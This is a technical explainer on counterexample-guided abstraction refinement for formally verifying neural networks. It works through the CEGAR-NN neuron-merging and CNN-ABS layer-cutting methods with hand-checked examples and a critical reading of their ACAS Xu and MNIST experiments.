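# Abstraction-refinement for neural network verification

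## The abstraction-refinement loop

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the field that proves properties of software and hardware mathematically. It aims to show that a trained network never produces some unwanted output for any input in a given range. Testing can't show this, because the range usually contains infinitely many inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out a faulty answer on an untested input.

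Proofs cover the points between tested inputs, but the computation they need grows very quickly with the size of the network. Abstraction-refinement is one way to reduce it. A program replaces the network with a coarser version that is easier to analyse and whose outputs bound those of the original, then tries to prove the property on the coarse version. If the proof succeeds, the property holds for the original as well. If it fails, the program restores some of the missing detail and tries again. Most of the research since 2020 is about which detail to restore first.

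### ReLU networks and verification queries

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer (any layer between the input and the output) takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Hidden layer i therefore computes Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where Wᵢ holds the weights and Bᵢ the biases. The output layer does the same without the ReLU.

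Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, use an example small enough to check by hand. It has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y:

v₁ = ReLU(x),  v₂ = ReLU(−x),  y = v₁ + 2v₂

For x = 3 the hidden values are 3 and 0, so y = 3. For x = −1 they are 0 and 1, so y = 2.

A verification query ⟨N, P, Q⟩ consists of a network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output. The verifier determines whether some input x satisfies P while N(x) satisfies Q. Because Q describes the *unwanted* behaviour, SAT (satisfiable) means that the property is violated, and the verifier returns the violating input as a counterexample. UNSAT means that no such input exists and the property holds.

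Much of the theory assumes a single output y and an unwanted condition of the form y > c, for some constant c. Some real properties already look like this. One of the ACAS Xu properties requires a certain score to stay below a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Properties over several outputs need a few extra neurons. Suppose a network has outputs y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the unwanted behaviour is "y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃". Elboher and colleagues append two neurons,

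t₁ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁),  t₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₃),

and a new output z = t₁ + t₂. Neither t₁ nor t₂ can be negative, so z > 0 exactly when at least one of the two inequalities holds, and the query now has the required form with c = 0. An "and" works too: a and b are both positive exactly when the smaller of them is, and a ReLU network can compute the smaller one as a − ReLU(a − b). The additions are tiny next to the network itself.

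### Why size costs so much

A ReLU neuron has two linear phases. When active it passes its input through unchanged, and when inactive it outputs zero. Once every neuron's phase is fixed, the network is a linear function on the matching piece of the input space, which a linear programming solver can handle quickly. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases. Verifiers search through these by case splitting. They assume that a neuron is active, look for an input that violates the property being verified, and if they find none, go back and assume that the neuron is inactive.

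Katz and colleagues stated that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves it quickly in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the published proofs. They also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, but becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit. An earlier version of the article, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), identifies the number of ReLU nodes as the parameter behind the hardness. This gives a theoretical reason for coarsening, since removing ten ReLU neurons from a query can divide the worst-case number of combinations of active and inactive states by 1,024.

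The worst case overstates the work needed in practice. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, and so nominally 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Reluplex, the verification algorithm of Katz and colleagues, proved the threshold property above on 41 of these networks with about 1.5 million case splits in total. The researchers often found that splitting on roughly a tenth of the neurons settled all the others. The 41 proofs still took about 110 hours of computing, and Reluplex timed out on four other networks.

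A verifier is *sound* if its answers are correct: it returns SAT only when a violating input exists, and UNSAT only when none does. It is *complete* if it can settle every query given enough time. An incomplete verifier may stop with "unknown". These are properties of the algorithm, and implementations can fall slightly short of them. The Reluplex program used floating-point arithmetic with periodic checks on the accumulated rounding error, and its developers listed firmer soundness guarantees as future work.

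### One inequality, and what it leaves open

Write N̄ for the abstract network, the coarser stand-in for N. The whole method rests on one implication:

*If N(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every allowed input x, and N̄(x) never exceeds c, then N(x) never exceeds c.*

The proof is the chain N(x) ≤ N̄(x) ≤ c. A network N̄ with N(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every input x is an over-approximation of N, and if ⟨N̄, P, Q⟩ is UNSAT, so is ⟨N, P, Q⟩.

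The converse fails. Elboher and colleagues give an input x₀ with N(x₀) = 3 and N̄(x₀) = 5. If the goal is to show that the output never exceeds 10, the overestimate of 2 does not matter. If the goal is to show that it never exceeds 4, the verifier can return x₀ as a counterexample because 5 > 4, even though the original network outputs only 3. This counterexample is spurious, which a single forward pass of x₀ through N is enough to reveal. A finer abstract network with output 3.5 at x₀ would eliminate it.

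A more general form of over-approximation does not require a single output. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022) require only that N̄ can produce every output that N can produce on allowed inputs. In their example, x lies between −1 and 1, two intermediate neurons both equal x, and the output is always 0. They delete one of these neurons and turn the other into an input that can take any value in [−1, 1], independently of x. The abstract output can now be as high as 2, which is still low enough to prove that N's output never reaches 5. But if the query is whether the output can reach 1, the verifier can return a counterexample with x = 1, the freed neuron at 1 and an output of 2. To check it, one runs only x = 1 through N, because the freed neuron is not an input of N. The output is 0, so the counterexample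 is spurious.

### The loop and why it stops

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, turns these pieces into an algorithm. It calls an existing verification tool, the backend verifier, for every query.

1. Build an abstract network N̄ that over-approximates N.
2. Give ⟨N̄, P, Q⟩ to the backend verifier. If the answer is UNSAT, stop and return UNSAT.
3. If the answer is SAT, take the counterexample x and compute N(x). If N(x) satisfies Q, stop and return SAT, with x as the evidence.
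4. Otherwise x is spurious. Restore some of the removed detail, so that N̄ follows N more closely, and go back to step 2.

If the backend is sound, both of the loop's possible answers are correct. An UNSAT answer carries over to N through the inequality, and the loop returns SAT only after checking the violating input on N itself. The termination argument also assumes that refinement eventually restores N. Step 1 does all the coarsening, and each later round undoes part of it. Because a network has finitely many neurons, N̄ becomes identical to N after finitely many rounds, and any counterexample found then is real. Ostrovsky and colleagues state as a lemma that the loop is sound and complete if the backend is sound and complete and refinement reaches N after finitely many steps. An incomplete backend can still be useful, but it may make the loop incomplete.

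The guarantee doesn't cover running time. In the worst case, the loop runs every failed round and then the full query, which takes longer than verifying the original network directly. A single refinement step may not remove the counterexample that prompted it, and Elboher and colleagues note that ruling out one spurious input may take several steps in a row. The argument holds for any order of restoration, so a poor choice in step 4 only delays the correct answer.

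### From model checking to neural networks

The loop comes from model checking, a technique that examines every reachable state of a finite system such as a circuit or a communication protocol. The number of states grows very quickly with the size of the system, so engineers had long grouped states by hand. In 2000 Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated both the grouping and its refinement in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. They credit the idea of refining from counterexamples to earlier work by Robert Kurshan, whose method either kept a variable intact or let it take any value. Their method allowed many degrees of coarseness between these two options.

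Their example is a traffic light with the states red, green and yellow, and the property that the light always returns to red. The abstraction merges green and yellow into one state, "go". Because the real light moves from green to yellow, the merged state has a transition to itself. The abstract light can therefore stay on "go" forever, which is a spurious counterexample. The algorithm follows such a run until the first point where no real run can match it, and splits the merged state there.

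There are usually several ways to split. The best is the coarsest one that still eliminates the counterexample, because it leaves the smallest model to check. In model checking, where the method began, Clarke and colleagues proved that finding this split is NP-hard, so they used a fast heuristic instead. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells), their method found a subtle error after three refinement steps. Two versions of the standard model checker had failed on the same design.

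Ten years later, Pulina and Tacchella applied the idea to neural networks in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their network predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's position from its six joint angles, and they wanted to prove that the prediction stays inside a safe interval. The network used the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of ReLU. They kept every neuron but covered the curve with boxes of width p, where a smaller p gives a tighter abstraction. The curve's slope is at most 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 across each box, and boxes of height p/4 are enough to contain it.

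After each spurious counterexample, the program divided p by 1.1 for all neurons at once. Pulina and Tacchella acknowledged that the counterexample triggers this step but does not guide it. Elboher and colleagues later described the refinement as arbitrary, although "uniform" seems more accurate because the method does not choose among neurons. The termination argument above does not apply, because p shrinks without reaching zero.

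The hidden layer in the experiments had only three neurons. Katz and colleagues put the limit of this line of work at 20 hidden nodes, and Elboher and colleagues put it at a few dozen neurons. The target was an output between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, but the tightest interval the program could prove was −0.575 to 0.575 metres, which took 11 rounds and about six seconds.

Two of their measurements are still useful. The first shows how quickly checking time grows with precision. For an easy property, a single check took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, about 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and roughly 27 hours with p = 0.005, which is a strong reason to start with a coarse abstraction. The second measures the effect of retraining on a spurious counterexample. When they added one such input, correctly labelled, to the training data and retrained, the provable interval shrank to ±0.4. For ten control networks,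 each retrained with one random extra input, the interval was between ±0.47 and ±0.6. This evidence is thin, since it comes from one tiny network and uses the counterexample for retraining rather than refinement, but it suggests that spurious counterexamples mark a network's weak spots.

### Fewer neurons or looser neurons

There are two broad ways to coarsen a network. One makes it smaller, for instance by merging similar neurons or cutting off a layer, so that the backend has fewer ReLUs to split on. The other, which Pulina and Tacchella used, keeps every neuron but replaces the activation function with a looser approximation that is easier to reason about.

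Loosening needs neuron bounds, a lower and an upper limit on each neuron's value over all allowed inputs, and so do some of the methods that shrink the network. The simplest way to get them is interval arithmetic, which pushes ranges through the network in place of numbers. Take the two-neuron example again and let x lie in [−1, 3]:

- The input of v₁ is x, with range [−1, 3], so after the ReLU v₁ lies in [0, 3].
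- The input of v₂ is −x, with range [−3, 1], so v₂ lies in [0, 1].
- The output y = v₁ + 2v₂ therefore lies in [0, 3 + 2·1] = [0, 5].

The true maximum is 3, at x = 3. The bound of 5 is valid but loose, because it combines v₁ = 3, which needs x = 3, with v₂ = 1, which needs x = −1. The bounds alone are enough to show that the query y > 5 is UNSAT, but they can't decide y > 4. For that query, a verifier that treats the two ranges as independent will return a spurious counterexample.

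Both neurons in this example are unstable because their inputs can be negative or positive. If the network's input is narrowed to [1, 3], v₁ is always active and v₂ is always inactive, so the network reduces to y = x and no case split is needed. Verifiers put so much work into computing good bounds because tighter bounds can eliminate case splits in this way.

A linear relaxation is a tighter way to loosen an unstable neuron. It replaces the ReLU with linear inequalities that contain it. If the neuron's input z ranges over [l, u], with l below zero and u above, its output v satisfies

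v ≥ 0,  v ≥ z,  v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

which describes a triangle around the bent graph of the ReLU. In the example the upper inequalities are v₁ ≤ 3(x + 1)/4 and v₂ ≤ (3 − x)/4. Together they give y ≤ (x + 9)/4, which is at most 3 on the allowed range. That settles the query y > 4 without a single case split, because the inequalities keep both neurons tied to the same x. The relaxation is still loose in the middle (at x = 0 it permits 2.25, where the network outputs 0), and in deeper networks the slack can build up from layer to layer.

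Refining a loosened network means making some neurons exact again or splitting them into their phases. Sometimes the purpose is a tighter result rather than speed. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) compares refinement by splitting with the same abstraction left unrefined, on networks that process sequences. Refinement produced tighter robustness certificates but took longer in every configuration, because each split creates branches whose later bounds the program must recompute.

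### The usual test material

Most early results in this area use ACAS Xu. Its developers compressed a two-gigabyte lookup table into 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons spread over six hidden layers. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A typical property is that this advisory is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead.

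Properties like that need an aviation expert to write them, whereas robustness queries need no such expertise and apply to any classifier. Given an input x₀ and a distance δ, the question is whether some x within δ of x₀ in every coordinate receives a different label. The inputs usually come from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The question is then whether changing each of the 784 pixels by at most δ can make another digit score higher than the correct one.

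Run times can depend heavily on δ. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network around a fixed point and proved robustness in 6 seconds for δ = 0.01, 1,331 seconds for δ = 0.05 and 14,560 seconds for δ = 0.1. A larger δ probably leaves more neurons unstable, and unstable neurons force case splits.

Several of these studies use Marabou as their backend, a verifier that began as a from-scratch re-implementation of Reluplex, according to the system description *Marabou 2.0* (2024). Elboher et al. and Ostrovsky et al. both build on it and measure their gains against plain Marabou. Their reported speed-ups are therefore relative to Marabou, which may not be the fastest verifier available.

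Every system built on the loop has to make three choices. The first is what to coarsen, whether by removing neurons or by loosening them. The second is how much to coarsen before the first query, since a very coarse start may waste many rounds and a finer one makes even the first query slow. The third is what to restore first after each spurious counterexample. Soundness and termination hold for any order of restoration, so only measured run times can justify a clever order.

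## CEGAR-NN: merging neurons with the same effect on the output

Elboher and colleagues coarsen a network by merging pairs of neurons in the same hidden layer. Each merge removes one neuron, and their program refines the result by splitting merged neurons. The backend verifier receives only ordinary ReLU networks, so most existing tools can be used. The name CEGAR-NN comes from a follow-up by Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*.

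The abstract network's output must never fall below the original's, so merging two arbitrary neurons isn't safe. A replacement must be at least as large as the original neuron if increasing that neuron raises the output, and no larger if increasing it lowers the output. A typical neuron has both effects, because it feeds some paths that raise the output and others that lower it, and one replacement can't in general meet both conditions. The program therefore rewrites the network before merging any neurons.

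### Sorting neurons by their effect

The rewriting replaces each hidden neuron with several copies. Every copy keeps all the incoming weights, so it computes the same value as the original neuron, but each outgoing weight is assigned to exactly one copy. The next layer therefore receives the same totals as before, and the network's output stays the same for every input.

The program first divides the outgoing weights by sign. A *pos* copy takes the positive ones and a *neg* copy takes the negative ones. It then works backwards from the output and divides them again by where they lead. A neuron is *inc* if increasing it increases the output, and *dec* if decreasing it increases the output. The output neuron itself is trivially inc. Once every neuron in a layer has a label, the labels in the layer before it follow:

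| Outgoing weights of the copy | Neurons they lead to | Label of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| positive | inc | pos, inc |
| positive | dec | pos, dec |
| negative | inc | neg, dec |
| negative | dec | neg, inc |

Elboher and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron whose outgoing weights are 2, 1 and −3, leading to an inc, a dec and an inc neuron respectively. The program splits it into three copies. The first keeps the weight 2 and is pos and inc, the second keeps the weight 1 and is pos and dec, and the third keeps the weight −3 and is neg and dec. A fourth copy would have no outgoing weights, so the program doesn't need it.

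The formal definition of inc requires the output to rise strictly when the neuron's value increases. In a ReLU network this can fail, because a later neuron that stays at zero doesn't pass the increase on. The method only needs the weaker condition that increasing an inc neuron's value never lowers the output.

In the worst case, the rewritten network has four times as many hidden neurons as the original, so the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network become 1,200. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, avoid two-thirds of that growth by using only the inc and dec labels, which at most doubles the network. An inc copy can have both positive weights to inc neurons and negative weights to dec neurons, because both push the output up.

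### The merge rule and its proof

CEGAR-NN merges two neurons j and k only if they sit in the same hidden layer and share both labels. Call the replacement t. For every neuron p in the previous layer and q in the next one, the new weights are

w̄(p, t) = max{w(p, j), w(p, k)} if j and k are inc,

w̄(p, t) = min{w(p, j), w(p, k)} if j and k are dec,

w̄(t, q) = w(j, q) + w(k, q) in both cases.

Elboher and colleagues assume that all biases are zero. Liu and colleagues allow nonzero biases, and give the merged neuron the larger bias when merging inc neurons and the smaller one when merging dec neurons. This is the same rule as before, because a bias can be treated as the weight on an extra neuron whose value is always 1.

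The claim is that one merge never lowers the output, so that N̄(x) ≥ N(x). The original paper omits the proof for lack of space, but it is short. Take two inc neurons. Nothing before their layer has changed, so j, k and t all receive the same values uₚ from the previous layer. If these values are non-negative, then

Σₚ max{w(p, j), w(p, k)}·uₚ ≥ Σₚ w(p, j)·uₚ,

and the same holds for k. ReLU never reverses an inequality, so t is at least as large as both j and k. Each neuron q in the next layer now receives (w(j, q) + w(k, q))·t. It would receive exactly this amount in the original network if j and k both rose to the value of t. Raising an inc neuron never lowers the output, so N̄(x) ≥ N(x). For two dec neurons the minimum makes t no larger than either of them, and lowering a dec neuron never lowers the output.

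The argument also holds for any number of merges in a row, because merging preserves the labels. The sum and the maximum of two positive weights are both positive, so every remaining neuron still moves the output in the same direction.

The proof requires the values uₚ to be non-negative. This holds from the second hidden layer onwards, because ReLU outputs are never negative, but the first hidden layer takes the network's inputs, which can be negative. The rule fails, for example, on the small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x). Both of its hidden neurons are pos and inc, so the merged neuron has incoming weight max{1, −1} = 1 and outgoing weight 3, and the abstract network computes 3·ReLU(x). At x = −1 it outputs 0, but the original outputs 2.

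Measuring each input from its lower limit solves the problem. If x lies in [−1, 3], then x′ = x + 1 is never negative, and the two neurons become ReLU(x′ − 1) and ReLU(−x′ + 1). Merging them, biases included, gives 3·ReLU(x′ + 1), which is 3 at x = −1 and stays above the original throughout the range. Elboher and colleagues state their lemma for every input, mention non-negativity only in the caption to an example, and don't describe such a shift. Two of the ACAS Xu inputs are angles, which can be negative, so it is unclear how their program treated the first layer.

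In a coarsened network, a neuron's inc copies give upper bounds on its original value, and its dec copies give lower bounds. An inc neuron in the next layer takes input from inc copies through positive weights and from dec copies through negative weights. Interval arithmetic combines upper and lower bounds in the same way, but it produces two fixed numbers for each neuron, whereas these bounds still depend on the input.

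### Three neurons merged by hand

Elboher and colleagues give an example with three neurons that are all pos and inc. The values x₁ and x₂ come from earlier ReLU neurons, so they can't be negative:

v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂),  v₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂),  v₃ = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂),

y = 5v₁ + 3v₂ + 4v₃.

Merging v₁ and v₂ gives a neuron with incoming weights max{1, 4} = 4 and max{−2, −1} = −1, and with outgoing weight 5 + 3 = 8:

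y = 8·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂).

Merging v₃ into it as well leaves the incoming weights at 4 and −1 and raises the outgoing weight to 12:

y = 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂).

For the input (1, 0), the three neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, and the original output is 5 + 12 + 8 = 25. The first merge raises the output to 40 and the second to 48. In this example v₂ has the largest weight on both inputs, so the fully merged neuron is v₂ with a larger outgoing weight.

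### How far to merge before the first query

If the program keeps merging neurons until no two in a layer share both labels, each hidden layer ends up with at most four neurons, however wide it was. Elboher and colleagues call this *abstraction to saturation*. It shrinks an ACAS Xu network to at most 24 hidden neurons.

Their alternative, *indicator-guided abstraction*, stops merging earlier in the hope of needing fewer rounds. The program picks a set of sample inputs that satisfy P, merges one pair of neurons at a time, and after each merge checks whether the property still holds at every sample. It stops when the property fails at a sample where the original network behaves correctly, because that sample is already a spurious counterexample and querying the backend about such a coarse network would be of little use. The first query can still return a spurious counterexample at an input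 that wasn't sampled.

The order of merging matters because the program stops partway. All the inaccuracy comes from replacing two incoming weights with their maximum or minimum, so the program looks for pairs of neurons whose incoming weights are close. For each pair, it finds the largest gap between corresponding incoming weights, then merges the pair with the smallest such gap. In the example above, the gap is 3 for v₁ and v₂, 2 for v₂ and v₃, and 1 for v₁ and v₃, so the program merges v₁ and v₃ first. Elboher and colleagues report that comparing all pairs took negligible time relative to the verification queries.

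They ran both versions on the same ACAS Xu queries, with a 20-hour limit and everything else identical. Contrary to their expectations, saturation was almost always faster. They suggest that Marabou solves the very coarse queries so easily that the extra rounds add little time. In the saturation runs that finished, the final network had 268.8 neurons on average, compared with 310 in the original, including inputs and outputs.

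This result also makes the rule for choosing pairs less important. Saturation merges everything that can merge, so the groups are the same whatever the order. The order of neurons can then matter only during refinement.

### Which neuron to split off

After many merges, each abstract neuron stands for a group of original neurons. Refinement splits one original neuron from its group and leaves the rest merged. Any grouping that respects the labels gives an over-approximation, so the program can split off any neuron. Elboher and colleagues also state that a split never raises the abstract output. If N̄′ is the refined network, then N(x) ≤ N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x).

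The second inequality needs a precaution that isn't in the paper. Its proof relies on the groups alone determining the abstract weights, whatever the order of the merges. That is true within one layer but can fail across two neighbouring layers. Suppose neurons a and b feed neurons c and d, with weight 1 from a to c and from b to d, and weight 0 on the other two edges. Merging a with b first and then c with d leaves a single edge of weight max{1, 1} = 1. Merging c with d first leaves an edge of weight 1 + 1 = 2. Both results are valid over-approximations. But in the first one, separating a from b again produces two edges of weight 1, and if a and b are both 1, the value of the neuron merged from c and d can rise from 1 to 2. Computing the weights as if the later layers had merged first avoids this, but makes the network looser.

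To choose the neuron, the program runs the spurious counterexample x through both the original and the abstract network. Let v be an original neuron and v̄ the abstract neuron that now stands for it. The importance score of v is

max |w − w̄| · |v(x) − v̄(x)|,

where the maximum runs over the incoming edges, w is the weight of an edge into v, and w̄ is the matching weight into v̄. The first factor measures how much merging has distorted the weights, whatever the input. The second measures how much it has distorted the neuron's value on this particular counterexample. The program splits off the neuron with the highest score.

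Suppose the backend returns (1, 0) as a spurious counterexample for the fully merged example. On this input, the merged neuron has the value 4, and the original neurons v₁, v₂ and v₃ have the values 1, 4 and 2. For v₁, the larger weight difference is |1 − 4| = 3 and the value difference is also 3, so its score is 9. For v₃, both differences are 2, so its score is 4. v₂ has the same weights and value as the merged neuron, so its score is 0. The program therefore splits off v₁.

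Elboher and colleagues end the example there and don't calculate how each possible split changes the output, so the outputs in the following table are new calculations. At (1, 0), the original network outputs 25, and the abstract network outputs 48 before the split.

| Neuron split off | Its score | Neurons still merged | Abstract output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 9 | v₂ and v₃ | 5·1 + 7·4 = 33 |
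| v₂ | 0 | v₁ and v₃ | 3·4 + 9·2 = 30 |
| v₃ | 4 | v₁ and v₂ | 4·2 + 8·4 = 40 |

The best neuron to remove from the group is v₂, which has a score of zero. Its value of 4 was the group's maximum, so v₁ and v₃ were also counted at 4. Removing v₂ lowers the value for the remaining pair to 2. The score doesn't reflect this drop because it measures how far a neuron is from its group, not how far the group's value would fall without that neuron.

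The result doesn't depend much on the outgoing weights. If all three are 4, the original output is 28 and the merged one is again 48. Splitting off v₁ then gives 36, v₂ gives 32 and v₃ gives 40, so the ranking is the same. At this input, v₁ becomes the best choice only if its outgoing weight is more than twice that of v₃, and the score doesn't use outgoing weights.

A poor choice of which neuron to split off can add a full round of refinement. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1 and that the query is whether y can exceed 31. The original network's largest output is 25, at (1, 0), so the correct answer is UNSAT. If the program splits off v₂, the abstract output never exceeds 30, so the next query returns UNSAT. If it splits off v₁, the abstract output can still reach 33. The backend can then return another spurious counterexample, and the second split restores the original network.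 In this example, the rule for choosing pairs in indicator-guided abstraction produces the better of the two abstract networks, because it merges v₁ with v₃ first and leaves v₂ alone.

The example shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a large improvement, but one small example can't show that the score works badly on real networks. In the deeper layers of a saturated network, w̄ is a sum over a whole group of source neurons, and v̄(x) includes errors from earlier layers, so exact zeros are probably rare there. Instead of using the score, a program could calculate the output after every possible split and then choose, as the later system LiNNA does.

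### What the 2020 experiments measured

The main results, published in 2020, all use ACAS Xu networks, with Marabou as the backend and a limit of 20 hours per query. Elboher and colleagues compared CEGAR-NN, starting from saturation, with Marabou running directly on the original networks. One set of queries checked two properties on each of the 45 networks, and the other tested robustness around 20 input points for each network, with δ = 0.1.

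| | 90 property queries | 900 robustness queries |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by CEGAR-NN | 58 | 805 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Median query time, CEGAR-NN | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Median query time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Average size of the final abstract network | 385 neurons | 104.4 neurons |

The median times cover only the queries that both tools solved. The paper's strongest results are on the first set, where CEGAR-NN's median was about 17 minutes, compared with almost 18 hours for the other tool. CEGAR-NN also solved 23 more queries in that set.

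These results are also hard to explain by the usual argument for merging, that a smaller network is easier to verify, because the final networks were larger than the 310-neuron originals. Elboher and colleagues presume that the queries were still easier because many of the original neurons remained merged. The number of neurons may also overstate the difficulty. When the program has fully restored both the pos and the neg copy of a neuron with the same inc or dec label, the two copies receive identical inputs and are always in the same phase, so one case split can determine the phase of both.

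The final network sizes roughly indicate how many refinement steps the program needed. A saturated ACAS Xu network has at most 34 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, and each split adds one. Reaching 385 neurons therefore takes about 350 splits, and the published algorithm calls the backend after each one. As future work, Elboher and colleagues list larger splits that would divide a group into two parts of any size.

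On the robustness queries, CEGAR-NN cut the median time by more than 99% but solved fewer queries than Marabou alone. Marabou solved all 805 queries that CEGAR-NN solved, plus 88 on which CEGAR-NN failed. The medians leave out those 88 queries, where abstraction did worst. If CEGAR-NN saves 15 seconds per query, it would take about 4,800 queries to make up for a single 20-hour timeout. For these robustness queries, trying CEGAR-NN briefly and then switching to the original network would make more sense than letting CEGAR-NN run to the time limit.

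The robustness queries were also fairly well suited to a coarse method. Elboher and colleagues chose input points where the network's preferred advisory scored much better than the runner-up, and asked only whether the runner-up could catch up within distance δ of those points. They expected most answers to be UNSAT for small δ. With such a wide margin, an abstract network can overestimate the output considerably and still suffice to prove the property. This is consistent with the final networks being only about a third of the original size.

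The reported times also exclude rewriting the network, merging neurons, checking counterexamples and choosing splits. They count only the time Marabou spent on queries, summed over all the rounds. This hardly matters when the queries take a quarter of an hour. But when they take 0.026 seconds in total, the Python program around Marabou may well have taken longer than Marabou itself, so a user would probably save less time than the reported gain of more than 99% suggests.

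Later groups got less impressive results from CEGAR-NN. Cohen and colleagues ran it on ACAS Xu robustness queries with a time limit of two hours instead of 20, and it finished 397 queries and timed out on 501. Liu and colleagues report that their system is 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than CEGAR-NN.

In the 2020 experiments, Elboher and colleagues varied the starting network and compared the whole system with plain Marabou, but they didn't test the refinement score against another score or a random order of splits. In *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022) call it well known that the choice of heuristics can strongly affect performance, citing the 2020 paper. That paper's comparison between saturation and early stopping supports the claim for the starting network. For the order of refinement, the paper gives a plausible argument and a worked example,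 but no measurements.

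## CNN-ABS: cutting off a layer and restoring neurons by importance

CEGAR-NN merges neurons in every hidden layer. CNN-ABS, which Ostrovsky and colleagues built for image classifiers, is cruder. It picks one layer, disconnects it from everything before it, and lets its neurons take any values within fixed limits. If the resulting query is too coarse, the program reconnects neurons in order of an importance score. Ostrovsky and colleagues also ran it with a random order, a test that the CEGAR-NN experiments lacked.

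### How a convolutional network is wired

Each neuron in a fully connected layer takes every value of the previous layer as input. In a *convolution layer*, each neuron takes only a small window of those values, and all the neurons use the same weights. A *max-pooling layer* has no weights and outputs the largest value in each window. Image classifiers usually begin with several convolution and max-pooling layers and end with a few fully connected ones.

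A small network for 28-by-28-pixel images might start with a convolution layer that uses 3-by-3 windows. These fit into the image at 26 × 26 = 676 positions, so the layer has 676 neurons. A second layer of the same kind has 24 × 24 = 576 neurons, and is followed by a fully connected layer of 40 neurons and the outputs. With a ReLU on each hidden neuron, the network has 1,292 ReLUs. Real convolution layers usually use several sets of weights, which multiplies the counts.

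### Cutting the layer

CNN-ABS builds its first abstract network in four steps.

1. It chooses the deepest convolution or max-pooling layer that has no fully connected layer before it.
2. It computes neuron bounds for this layer over all the inputs that the query allows.
3. It deletes the incoming edges of every neuron in the layer and treats these neurons as new inputs, each free to take any value between its bounds.
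4. It prunes every neuron that no longer has a path to the output.

The program cuts the small network at the second convolution layer. That layer's 576 neurons become inputs, the 676 neurons before them disappear, and only the 40 ReLUs of the fully connected layer remain.

The abstraction is sound because the bounds are valid. For any allowed image x, the original values of the chosen layer lie within their bounds, so the free inputs can take those values. The rest of the network is unchanged, so it then computes N(x). The abstract network can therefore produce every output N can, and if it has no unwanted outputs, N has none either.

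Refinement reconnects some of the freed neurons and restores the earlier neurons that they need. A reconnected neuron computes its original value, since CNN-ABS doesn't alter anything before the cut. The neuron could already take that value while it was free, so reconnecting it can only remove possible outputs. CEGAR-NN needs a precaution about the order of merges to get the same guarantee. Reconnecting the whole layer restores the original network.

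Existing verifiers can handle these networks because a free neuron is another input with a lower and an upper limit. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose the same method for passing Marabou an abstraction that merges neurons instead of cutting off a layer.

### What a cut loses

The small example that Ostrovsky and colleagues give, with two neurons that always cancel, shows where the inaccuracy comes from. For x in [−1, 1], it sets

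h₀ = x,  h₁ = x,  y = h₀ − h₁,

so the output is always 0. Freeing h₁ lets y range over [−2, 2], which still refutes the query y ≥ 5 but not y ≥ 1. The spurious counterexample is x = 1, h₁ = −1. (The paper's text prints h₁ = 1, which would make the output 0.) Reconnecting h₁ removes it.

The bounds on h₁ were already exact in this example, so better bounds can't repair this kind of error. The cut removed only the connection between h₁ and h₀, and without it the abstract network no longer guarantees that the two always cancel.

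The loss also makes single refinement steps hard to judge. If both neurons are free, y ranges over [−2, 2], the same as when only one is free, so reconnecting just one of them doesn't narrow the range. The range narrows only when both are reconnected. A program that tested one neuron at a time would therefore measure no benefit from restoring either.

The order can still matter when a layer contains several such pairs. Add two more neurons, h₂ = x and h₃ = x, and let

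y = (h₀ − h₁) + (h₂ − h₃)/10.

The true output is still 0, but the abstract network's output can reach 2.2 when all four neurons are free. For the query y ≥ 1, reconnecting h₀ and h₁ is enough, because h₂ and h₃ can then contribute at most 0.2. A program that starts with h₂ and h₃ has to reconnect all four. The neurons' values alone can't determine the better order, because all four have the same value on every input and differ only in their outgoing weights.

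### Why the method is for convolutional networks

Partial refinement adds few neurons when layers are sparsely connected. In the small network above, reconnecting one neuron of the second convolution layer restores the 9 neurons in its window, which together depend on 25 pixels. The abstract network grows from 40 ReLUs to 50. If the two convolution layers were fully connected layers of the same size, reconnecting the first neuron would restore all 676 neurons of the layer before it, and the network would grow from 40 ReLUs to 717. In a deeper fully connected network, reconnecting one neuron restores every earlier layer in full.

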